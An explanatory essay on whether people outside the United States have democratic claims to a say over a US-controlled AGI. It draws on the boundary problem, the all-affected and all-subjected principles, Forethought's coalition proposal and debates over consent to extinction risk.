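# Democratic Legitimacy Claims of Non-Americans over a US-Controlled AGI

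## What a US-controlled AGI is, and what it means to have a say in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026. If the United States comes to control one, 95.8 percent of humanity, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's count, will have had no vote on it. Political theorists ask whether any such power has democratic legitimacy, meaning a right to decide for others that comes from their having had a proper say in the decision or in choosing who makes it. They disagree about whether foreigners have a claim to a say in what a state does and, if so, what would satisfy it.

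### AGI and three forms of US control

The definition above comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought on how several governments might build AGI together. The definition requires a system to undercut human workers "at any level of expertise", so a model that did a good lawyer's work at twice the lawyer's fee would not qualify. Many people use the term for systems that meet a much lower standard. Under the note's draft treaty, a committee of experts would decide whether a system qualifies in doubtful cases.

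AGI counts as US-controlled if the final say over its development and use belongs to companies under US law, the US government, or a project in which the US holds the deciding vote.

Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic currently develop and control the models, within limits set by American legislators, regulators and courts. A person in Lagos can be a customer of these companies but cannot vote for the legislators who regulate them.

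Under a federal project, the US government would build AGI itself or direct the companies that do. American voters would then choose the people in charge, whereas they have no vote on a company's board. Forethought worries more that once one country controls superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), that country's leaders might use it to become dictators.

In a coalition project, the United States shares control with selected allied states. Forethought proposes giving the US 52 percent of the votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide those alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With 52 percent, the US could block any major decision, but it would need partners to pass one.

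A coalition also divides non-Americans into two groups. Allied publics, the citizens of the other states that join, gain some influence through their governments. Outsiders, who are not citizens of any participating state, do not. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single nation from deciding everything. That defence applies to the allies' position. Whether including allies gives outsiders anything is a separate and harder question.

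### Who leads in AI in December 2026

The strongest public models are American. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, a report published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 18 November 2026, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as the top three.

China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail proprietary ones by finding when a public proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A three-month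 gap can also mean a large difference in ability. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its index and the leading model 58.

The American AI industry is also more concentrated than the Chinese one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms, including a food-delivery company, produce competitive models. Concentration makes control easier, since a government that can direct three companies can direct most of the American frontier. Open weights loosen that control, because the US government can't recall a file that someone in Jakarta has already downloaded. But that person only gets a tool some months behind the best, and has no influence over what the leading companies build next.

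### Legitimacy as a right and legitimacy as acceptance

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on political legitimacy, opens with two questions: why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they? According to the essay, social scientists mostly study why people accept power and philosophers mostly study whether it is justified, and both call their subject legitimacy.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of legitimacy as acceptance. For him, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). In the moral sense, a regime is legitimate only if it has a right to rule, or if its use of coercion is justified, whatever its subjects think.

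Acceptance and the right to decide do not always go together. If most Brazilians told pollsters that they were content for Washington to control AGI, Washington would have acceptance in Brazil. That would not give it a right to decide for Brazilians, whose contentment might rest on poor information or the lack of any alternative. A body with every right to decide may also find that people ignore it. Opinion surveys measure acceptance, so establishing a right takes a further argument. The political theorist David Beetham supplied one: power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it, which requires more than their believing that it is legitimate.

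Some philosophers also distinguish legitimacy in the moral sense from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that a state may impose a just social order and still be illegitimate because of how it imposes it. If we extend his view beyond the state, an AGI project that shared its wealth generously with Kenya without consulting any Kenyans might be just but illegitimate.

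### Legitimacy from participation and legitimacy from results

A government can try to earn the right to rule by how it decides or by what it achieves. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf named these input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy is "government by the people", in which institutions respond to the preferences that the governed express, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy is "government for the people", in which policies solve the common problems of the governed. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf 2003) also includes in output legitimacy safeguards against the abuse of power, such as independent courts, bills of rights and veto positions. These safeguards make a government less effective, because it gets less done when many actors can block it.

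Scharpf makes two further points that matter for AGI. First, in national democracies, good performance on one side does not fully make up for failure on the other. He limits this claim to the national level, so anyone who applies it to the whole world has to argue for the extension. Second, the need for legitimation grows with the interests at stake. European institutions operated for decades without much democratic control, and he suggests that few people minded because the institutions' policies did not seem to threaten anything voters cared about strongly. People are unlikely to be as indifferent to AGI, because a technology that does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people affects almost everyone who works for a living.

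*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between procedures and outcomes, and finds that most normative research on the subject starts from outcomes. Researchers pick a danger or a benefit and look for rules that would reduce the danger or secure the benefit, but they have paid less attention to who makes the rules.

### The boundary problem

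Suppose a town of 6,000 voters holds a referendum on building a dam. The dam would bring the town cheap electricity but flood the next town up the valley, where another 4,000 voters live. In an honest count, the dam wins by 5,500 votes to 500.

The decision was democratic among those who took part, but the people whose houses will be flooded were not among them. Both towns could vote instead, but someone would have to decide that they should. If the first town votes on whether to admit its neighbours, the neighbours can complain that they had no vote on their own admission. If both towns vote on it, somebody has already admitted the neighbours. This is the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle who should be included in the vote, because every vote assumes an answer. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes it as a regress. A democracy needs a rule about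 who may take part before its first vote, and if a second democratic body chooses the rule, the same question arises about that body.

The same thing can happen between states. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius imagines a US government planning nuclear tests that will kill some people. It holds a referendum on whether to conduct them over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. Americans choose the border. On the view that existing states are the proper voting units, nobody can fault the decision as undemocratic, and Arrhenius treats this as a reason to reject the view. He also gives a real example. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice, though they would have borne most of the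 burden of a serious accident.

Some theorists, including Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan, concluded that democratic theory cannot itself settle who should take part in a decision. Arrhenius thinks they gave up too early, because if democracy is an ideal about the fair distribution of power, that ideal should imply who ought to take part. According to *Who Should Decide?* (2024), the literature offers two main solutions. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone the decision rules or coerces.

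Miller warns that enlarging the electorate may not help the people it brings in. If all 4,000 neighbours vote against the dam, it is still approved by 5,500 to 4,500. In a vote of all humanity on AGI, by contrast, Americans would be a minority of about 4 percent, so admitting everyone on equal terms would amount to handing over control. An American government has an obvious motive to refuse that, and people who want foreigners to have a say have a reason to consider forms weaker than an equal vote.

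Miller also observes that changing who votes is only one of three possible remedies. The town could instead shrink the reservoir to fit within its own land, or a regional authority could make decisions about dams in place of the town. For AGI, the corresponding options are to include outsiders in the decision, prevent American decisions from affecting people abroad, or move some decisions to another body. Preventing effects abroad looks hardest because the companies sell their models worldwide.

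### The forms a say can take

Having a great deal at stake does not always give a person a right to vote. Miller gives the example of a job appointment, where the candidates care more than anyone about the result, but nobody would put them on the selection committee. They can still demand that the committee give their interests due consideration. He thinks that in some cases people should also be able to put their views to the decision-makers directly, and that in fewer cases they should have a place in the deciding body. If we add a power to block decisions, a say can take four forms, from weakest to strongest: justification, hearing, veto and vote.

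Justification means that those in power give their reasons to the people concerned, who can then contest them. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that every state must provide security and order, and must also justify how it provides them. He was describing what a state owes the people under it, and extending this to foreigners requires a further argument.

In a hearing, the people up the valley can testify before the town council decides whether to build the dam. The council has to listen, but it remains free to build. Open consultation, which Tallberg and colleagues list as a direct way for the public to influence AI rules, is usually a hearing in this sense.

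A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not make one. Forethought's coalition would have nine founding members, six of whom would have to agree to any major decision. Any four members, however small, could therefore block one. They could not use that power to get a model released or to change what it was like.

A vote gives a person a share in making the decision, directly or through a representative. It ranks above a veto because votes can pass a proposal as well as defeat one, but the ranking is rough, since most people would rather have a veto of their own than one vote among billions. Not everyone needs the same amount of influence. Arrhenius holds that a person's influence should depend on how much they have at stake, so a person might have a vote on one decision and a hearing on another.

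### The decisions at stake

A say in AGI could concern several different things. Companies often promise to "democratise" AI, and *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the term: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of the profits, and democratic control over how society governs it. These can conflict. For example, a public that controlled AI might choose to restrict access to a dangerous model. Giving everyone on Earth cheap access to AGI would therefore not amount to giving them a say in it.

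Forethought has its own list of major decisions, written with a treaty in mind. Between them the two works cover five choices:

1. Whether to build AGI at all, and when to deploy it. Forethought's draft treaty names building AGI as the purpose of the organisation, so a state that joins has already agreed to it. People who would rather nobody built it would have to object before the treaty existed.

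2. What values to train into it. Developers set these out in a document that describes how a model should behave, often under the name of a model spec or a constitution. Forethought wants constraints on this document that would, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

3. Who may use it. This includes prices, limits on access and the release of weights. US decisions on access in 2026 already made it a practical concern for people abroad.

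4. How to share the gains. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who would count it a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast.

5. Whether to use it against other states, by military means or otherwise. Forethought would have the project promise not to violate any country's sovereignty with AI, as a benefit for non-members that refrain from training frontier models of their own. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so outsiders would have to rely on the project to keep its word.

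## The claim that everyone affected should have a say

The emperor Justinian's law code included the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form, the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. Dahl thought anyone was unlikely to find a better general principle of inclusion, but he raised doubts about it. A city's schools and its zoning rules affect different residents, so each decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics affected his country so profoundly.

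Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), recount these doubts and suggest that the results Dahl found absurd may be strengths. They illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if American voters had considered the project carefully and backed it, people in the countries with worse storms would have no democratic way to influence it. In the novel, their governments send spies and soldiers. A company that built AGI in California with the US government's approval would put people abroad in much the same position.

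### Why effects might matter more than borders

The political theorist Robert Goodin, the principle's best-known defender, begins with why neighbours vote together. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he argues that they have good reason to settle common rules together because people who live close together deal with each other more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, the state's decisions affected almost nobody abroad, so an electorate drawn by territory would have matched one drawn by effects. Today many decisions deeply affect people far away. Goodin argues that if neighbours were given a vote because of how decisions affect them, there is the same reason to give these people a vote.

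Anyone who rejects the claim that everyone affected should have a say needs another explanation of why voters in Maine and Hawaii should share an electorate. One possible explanation is that they live under the same laws, which is the idea behind the all-subjected principle.

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political theorist Mark Warren argues that all people have an equal claim to develop their abilities and to govern their lives together with others. A decision that one country makes democratically can feel like tyranny to people in another, because a fair vote does nothing for those who had no part in it.

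### Goodin's route to a world electorate

Dahl's wording doesn't specify what counts as being affected by a decision. Goodin tried to settle this in a 2007 article, and his argument led to an electorate of everyone on Earth. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz, a critic of the principle, reconstructs much of the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015). To illustrate it, suppose the US government must decide whether a company may release a model that would replace call-centre workers in Manila.

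1. Who is affected depends on what the government decides. If it allows the release, the workers lose their jobs. If it refuses, their lives go on as before.

2. What the government decides depends on who takes part. With the workers voting, the answer might be no. Without them, it might be yes.

3. A rule that admits only the people whom the decision actually affects therefore goes round in a circle. If the workers vote and win, nothing changes for them, and the rule implies that they should not have voted.

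4. The way out is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. The workers and the company's shareholders both get a vote, whatever the result.

5. But somebody chose the options. The agenda could have included a retraining fund for the workers, or using the company's computers to look for malaria drugs. Almost any dollar or hour could go to some other use that would help somebody else, so the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

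Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly every person on Earth would be able to vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He conceded that this was impractical and proposed looking for the closest workable arrangement. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he also argues that even an ideal democracy with no restriction on who votes should restrict what they vote about. In his 2024 chapter, he considers giving distant people a vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them.

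The first four steps are hard to reject, since nobody can draw up a list of voters from a result that does not exist yet. The fifth is more open to dispute, because a defender of the principle could count only the options that someone has seriously proposed, or only the effects that are reasonably likely. That would give a smaller electorate, but it would leave power with whoever makes the proposals.

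### Why AGI fits the principle

Goodin needs his fifth step to give someone in Lagos a vote on the school curriculum in Ohio, but not to give them a vote on whether to build AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If that is even roughly right, a decision to build AGI exposes everyone alive to the risk, whether or not the disaster happens, and a decision not to build it denies everyone the possible benefits. Since both options affect the same people, officials could list them before the vote.

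People in most of the world would also lose work to AGI. An accountant in Nairobi would have to compete with it as soon as her clients could buy it. Power would shift to the United States too, because a government that depended on American systems for its economy and defence would find it harder to refuse American demands. Its citizens' votes would then have less influence over what it did.

Certainty is the most doubtful of Goodin's four features, because forecasts of AGI's effects differ widely. The principle also fits some decisions about AGI much better than others. Whether to deploy it concerns everyone, but how Congress spends the resulting tax revenue mostly concerns Americans.

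### Influence in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On their view, one person, one vote is the right rule only where stakes are roughly equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* (2020), apply the idea to each decision separately, so the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much that decision affects their interests.

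Here is an example with invented numbers. Dana lives in Ohio and Ngozi lives in Lagos. Both are 40 and expect to live another 40 years. The world has 8.1 billion people, 340 million of them American, and everyone's stakes are like Dana's or Ngozi's.

The first decision is whether to deploy an AGI now or test it for another year. Deploying now adds one percentage point to the chance that it kills everyone. Each woman would lose 1 percent of 40 years, or about 146 days of expected life, so their votes should weigh the same. Americans would hold 4.2 percent of the total weight.

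The second decision is how Congress should spend $680 billion of tax revenue from AI companies. Congress is considering two plans, both of which keep the money in the United States. The choice between them is worth $2,000 to Dana and, through small effects on trade, $4 to Ngozi. So Dana's vote should weigh 500 times as much as Ngozi's, and Americans together would hold about 96 percent of the weight.

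A third plan would share the $680 billion equally among all human beings. Compared with paying $2,000 to each American, Ngozi would gain $84 and Dana would lose $1,916. Because this is a pure transfer, Americans would lose in total what everyone else would gain, about $651 billion, so each side would have half the weight.

| Decision | Dana's stake | Ngozi's stake | Americans' share of the weight |
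|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now or test for a year | 146 days of life | 146 days of life | 4.2% |
| Two plans for spending the revenue at home | $2,000 | $4 | about 96% |
| Pay Americans or share with the world | $1,916 | $84 | 50% |

The proportional version of the all-affected principle answers the objection that foreigners would run American domestic policy, but only while the agenda stays domestic. Adding the third plan cut the Americans' share from 96 percent to half, and their share falls further if a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Keeping that plan off the agenda requires an argument that the revenue belongs to Americans in the first place, and that argument can't come from the all-affected principle.

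Gains cause another difficulty. If Dana owned shares that would rise sharply if AGI were deployed early, her stake in the first decision would grow, and so would the weight of her vote. People who hoped to profit from the risk would have more power to approve it. Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms can create a right to participate. That rule would exclude Dana's potential gains, but someone would still have to decide whether a year's delay harms a patient waiting for a drug that AGI might discover.

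### Too many voters

Lagerspetz argues that because the principle rests on the ideal of self-rule, it must also exclude people whom a decision does not affect. He imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, on which a million others may also vote. The million, who have nothing at stake, can then outvote the 1,000. Goodin had argued that this does no harm, because people without an interest in the matter would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudice, trivial interests and a wish to run other people's lives.

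Random votes don't reliably cancel out, even if everyone behaves as Goodin assumes. If a million people vote by coin toss, the two sides typically end up several hundred votes apart. If the 1,000 split 600 to 400, the coin-tossers would overturn their decision about four times in ten.

Americans have reason to take this seriously, because in an equal world vote on whether AGI should teach in American public schools, foreigners would outnumber them by about 23 to one. The ideal of self-rule supports Ngozi's claim to a say in deployment, but it also supports Dana's claim to be left alone on schools.

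If a world vote is impractical, it does not follow that the largest practical group, such as the United States and its allies, should decide instead. Lagerspetz points out that the reasons against letting everyone decide may also be reasons against letting a large group decide, and that the principle gives no way to measure which partial electorate comes closest to the ideal. A coalition project would include more of the people AGI affects than the United States would alone, but Ngozi would still have no say, and allied voters would have no obligation to use their say on her behalf.

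Warren thinks the principle seems unworkable only if we assume that everyone affected, however slightly, must get an equal vote. He argues that a person's claim to a say grows with the damage to their essential interests, and that people can press such claims through protest, advocacy groups or legal standing as well as elections. He expects separate bodies for separate problems, like those that already exist for trade and climate, to handle many of these claims. Overlapping electorates are not unusual, since Dahl himself had counted 1,467 political entities in the New York metropolitan region. Warren's reply shows that the principle isn't absurd, but it also weakens what the principle promises, because an advocacy group can lose every argument it makes.

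### Whether being affected earns a vote

The political philosopher Laura Valentini challenges the basis of the principle. In *Who Should Decide?*, she distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it. Effects on other people usually matter to the second question, because whoever decides should take those people's interests into account. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which several men want to marry the same woman. The woman's choice will deeply affect the men she rejects, but they have no right to take part in it.

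Valentini also draws on her own experience in 2016, when she was an Italian citizen living in Britain and could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. The American result mattered more to her, because she could leave Britain but nobody could escape the effects of a US presidency. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. She suggests two reasons, neither of which is about how much was at stake. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the US presidency would be unworkable. Britain was also changing the terms on which those residents had moved there.

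Nozick's example persuades because the woman has a right to decide whom she marries. Letting the suitors vote would take away her control over her own life, which, as Warren points out, is what having a say is meant to protect. So the example supports the United States' case only where it has a comparable right. It plausibly has one over its own tax revenue, but it is much harder to see how it could have a right to add one percentage point to Ngozi's chance of being killed.

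Valentini's point about feasibility is stronger, but it counts against giving everyone affected a vote, not against giving them a weaker form of say. She accepts that political decisions should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, and treats how to do so as a practical matter. An American government could meet that demand by weighing foreign interests conscientiously, but people abroad would have no way to make it resume if it stopped.

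Critics may also say that affected people are owed compensation instead of a say. This is plausible for lost work, since a fund could pay the call-centre workers in Manila. But somebody would still have to decide which losses count and what they are worth, and the workers would have reason to want a say in that decision. Compensation would be impossible after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The US government could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but if they could not refuse the offer, it would be setting a price on their lives without their agreement.

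A decision can also affect people without wronging them. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery has no claim to a vote on its opening hours. A translator in Cairo who loses a client to a cheaper AI model seems to be in much the same position. The comparison weakens if AGI takes nearly all work, because the translator then has no other trade to move into. Lost work therefore gives people a weaker claim than the risk of death, but that claim grows stronger as the losses spread.

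Even when people have a claim to take part in a decision, their participation may not make the result acceptable. The political theorist Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), argues that some options should be ruled out whoever decides. Migrant workers might agree to give up basic rights in exchange for entry, but he does not think their agreement makes this permissible, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Likewise, if a poor country voted to accept a dangerous AGI in return for money, the vote may not make the deal acceptable.

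### Which public would democratise AI

Writers who want to democratise AI have run into the same boundary problem. Noorman and Swierstra argued in 2023 that everyone affected by AI technologies should have a say in the values built into them. Johannes Himmelreich pointed out the same year that companies can sell software and data almost anywhere, so the society that lives with AI is global.

One response is to claim a say for outsiders, but not an equal one. A company's employees take its orders and share its working life, while outsiders only feel the effects of what it does. On this view, employees have the stronger claim to an equal part in the company's decisions, and outsiders can still test products or give advice. The boundary problem is then much less serious, because it concerns equal power, which outsiders no longer claim.

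Other proposals would put technology companies under the control of a democratic state, and they treat that state's citizens as the public. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that would mean mainly American voters. If such a proposal succeeded completely, it would give Dana, but not Ngozi, power over the companies.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a short petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The petition concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. More than 133,000 people had signed it by 2026, according to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*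 (2026).

Under the second condition, the ban would stay until the public accepted the technology, however safe the scientists judged it. But the Statement does not define "the public."

Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said the developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did". But the poll published with the Statement surveyed Americans. In it, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The poll is good evidence of what Americans thought, but almost no evidence of what anyone else thought.

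Whether there is strong public buy-in could depend on which public is counted. Suppose the United States and its allies have one billion people, and 70 percent of them favour going ahead, compared with 30 percent of the other 7.1 billion. The coalition could truthfully claim strong public buy-in among its own citizens, even though only about 35 percent of humanity agreed. If the condition exists because superintelligence endangers everyone, counting the global public best fits its purpose.

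### The argument for humanity-wide consent

Some researchers go further and hold that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Rost attributes this view to Aguirre and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) illustrates the claim with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump it. Jumping it would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, observes that while this reckless driver at least asks his passengers, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk from the company's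 next model, GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but the complaint still stands because it is about imposing the risk without asking.

Paying for a chatbot is not agreeing to the construction of AGI, and many people use AI products because their jobs require it. This answers the possible objection that people consent by using the products.

A more serious difficulty is that requiring each person's consent, as medicine does with patients, would let any one of 8.1 billion people stop AGI. The same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Häggström therefore asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

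That consent would also have to cover more than one release. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent risk of human extinction for AI development to continue. If voters approved a 2 percent risk separately for each new model, humanity's chance of surviving all of them would fall below half by the thirty-fifth model.

Elections are also national. If Americans voted to go ahead in the election Häggström describes, they would be consenting to the risk only for themselves, and about 96 percent of the people bearing it would still have had no say. Including allied governments in the decision would add only their own citizens' consent. Ngozi might be safer if those governments insisted on more testing, but she still would not have consented.

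## The claim that everyone ruled should have a say

Many democratic theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, which in its usual form gives a vote on a law to everyone subject to it. They think that being affected by a decision is the wrong test for who should have a say. A change in American interest rates may affect both Dana in Ohio and Ngozi in Lagos, but only Dana has to pay American income tax, so under this principle only she has a claim to help choose the people who set that tax.

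The principle draws on Rousseau and Kant's idea that free people live under laws they give themselves. It also seems to leave electorates roughly as they are, since most of the people a state governs live on its territory. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022), a collection of working papers, Vuko Andrić defends the principle, and Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius argue against it.

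### Why governing might matter more than affecting

Andrić begins with a platitude, that democracy is government of the people by the same people, and builds an argument on it:

1. A group governs itself only if the people who govern and the people they govern are exactly the same.

2. In a democracy, people govern by making democratic decisions. A group should therefore make such a decision over a set of people only if the two have the same members.

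3. Democratic decisions give every member of the deciding group a right to take part.

4. So a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if, and only if, the group makes it over that person.

A defender of the all-affected principle could accept all four steps and add that a group makes a decision "over" everyone whose interests the decision affects. Andrić thinks this stretches the word, because governing people means binding or coercing them. One of his examples is a state choosing between subsidising its metal industry and its timber industry. People in a neighbouring state may have a massive economic interest in the choice, but it still seems to be the first state's to make.

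War is a harder case for Andrić, because a state that votes to attack its neighbour seems to owe the neighbour's citizens more than that. He agrees that no state should be entitled to make this decision, but denies that the reason is the neighbouring citizens' lack of a vote. The attack would be just as wrong if they could vote and the larger state outvoted them. Using AGI to attack another country would likewise be wrong whether or not its people had a vote.

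Another difficulty, which Goodin and Arrhenius raise, is that a state can go to war, leave a treaty or close its borders without passing any law. Its citizens surely have the same reason to want control over these decisions as over legislation. The decision to build AGI is of this kind, because a company can do it under existing law. A principle that covered only new laws would therefore give nobody, including Americans, a vote on it. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that the all-subjected principle may be best understood as part of the all-affected principle, in which being governed counts as an especially serious way of being affected.

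### Law, coercion and effective power

Even the legal version of the principle covers more people than its supporters tend to expect. On the simplest definition that Goodin and Arrhenius consider, a person is subject to a law if a court could try them for breaking it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists. Ngozi, in Lagos, is therefore subject to it, however unlikely she is to break it, and under the principle she should have a vote on it.

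David Miller proposes that foreigners should get a vote only if a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that nobody can count laws this way, since a legislature can put the same duties in one statute or ten. The few laws that apply to a person may also be the ones with the heaviest penalties. A single American law against training powerful models abroad could matter more to an engineer in Bangalore than Ohio's entire traffic code matters to a driver there. But weighing laws by how much they matter to people brings us back to asking how much the laws affect them.

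The political scientist Ludvig Beckman, another contributor to the volume, argues that law need not come from a state. He counts rules of conduct as law if there are further rules for making and changing them and somebody has the authority to settle what they require. Housing associations and corporations have law in this sense, and some pirates did too. An AI company's usage policy also appears to meet the definition. If it does, a customer in Lagos has a presumptive claim to a part in making that policy, though Beckman allows that other considerations can defeat such claims.

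Coercion is possible without law. A robber who orders a traveller to hand over his purse coerces him, but the order is not a law because it is not a general rule. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful AGI project might deal with each obstacle as it arose and never legislate. If only law gave people a claim to a vote, the people under such a project would have no claim because their rulers had written no rules, which would be a perverse result.

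A project might not need to make threats. If everyone knew that it could disable any army and shut down any laboratory, foreign governments would adjust their policies without being told. This is subjection to effective power, in which somebody else can decide what happens to you and you can neither resist nor leave. Republican philosophers call a closely related condition domination. If the point of self-government is that nobody else should control your life, effective power seems to matter as much as law. But it is harder to measure, because every large country has some power of this kind over its small neighbours, and few people think this alone entitles Canadians to vote in American elections.

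### Abizadeh and Miller on borders

The most developed argument about coercing foreigners concerns immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argued that a democracy has no right to control its borders alone. In his view, a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through institutions in which they can take part. Border controls, with their guards, fences and deportations, coerce people on both sides, so he concluded that the state owes foreigners this justification too.

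The argument depends heavily on the word "everyone" in the first premise, since many democrats would limit the claim to citizens. Abizadeh answers that drawing the line between citizens and foreigners also exercises power over the people left outside it. If rulers must justify their power to those under it, they must justify the line to those outsiders too. He concludes that the group to whom democratic power must be justified has no boundary in principle.

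Abizadeh defends the second premise by distinguishing actually coercing people from subjecting them to coercion. Without this distinction the premise would look false, because most people never try to enter the United States. The law against murder threatens everyone with prison, so even people who would never kill are subject to coercion. A Zambian who has never thought of moving to America is subject to coercion by its border controls in the same way. This matters because autonomy, on the account Abizadeh takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, requires sound mental capacities, enough worthwhile options and independence from the will of others. A threat of force invades people's independence even if it leaves them plenty of options.

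Abizadeh would give the weakest say over American visas to foreigners for whom entry has little value, and a stronger say to those who need entry to have a decent range of options. Citizens might have the strongest say. A global democratic body could also let each state control its own border, provided that foreigners had taken part in that decision.

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replied that coercion forces a person into a particular act, whereas prevention rules out one act and leaves the others open. Border controls may restrict freedom, but in his view prevention need not undermine autonomy, so it gives foreigners no democratic entitlement.

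In the same exchange, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2010) takes up Miller's example of Jane, who tells Peter that she won't come to dinner if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. As Miller says, she has ruled out an option without coercing him. But Abizadeh points out that states enforce their rules with violence. If Jane credibly threatened to kill Peter for eating there, she would be coercing him, even if he could still eat at every other restaurant. Most criminal laws also forbid things rather than command them, so if forbidding needed no democratic justification, a large part of the law would need none.

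Abizadeh seems right about threats, since Americans expect a vote on the criminal law even though it leaves them free to do almost anything except commit crimes. Miller's point still holds as a matter of degree, because a ban that takes almost nothing from someone gives them little to complain about, but Abizadeh already allows for this by letting the strength of people's say vary. Miller also accepts that prevention requires democratic justification if it leaves people without an adequate range of valuable options. The two philosophers therefore agree that foreigners who have lost a great deal should have a say, and disagree about whether the rest should have a weak say or none.

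### Withholding AGI and stopping others from building it

Suppose the United States refuses to let anyone in Kenya use its AGI. The refusal itself resembles Jane's, since she withholds her company and threatens nobody. But if the United States enforces its refusal with a law threatening prison for anyone who smuggles the model's weights to Nairobi, every Kenyan is subject to coercion on Abizadeh's account.

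The result of Miller's test would depend on what options Kenyans have left. While AGI is one useful product among many, they have plenty. If Kenyan firms could no longer sell anything without it, and Kenyan hospitals had to do without treatments that were routine elsewhere, his exception would begin to apply.

Suppose the United States announces that it will seize and imprison anyone, anywhere, who trains an AGI outside its own project. This closely fits Abizadeh's definition of a coercive threat. The government communicates the threat to deter people, they believe it can and will carry it out, and the punishment involves force against their bodies. Billions of people who could never train a model would be subject to the threat along with the few who could, and all would be owed a say in the ban.

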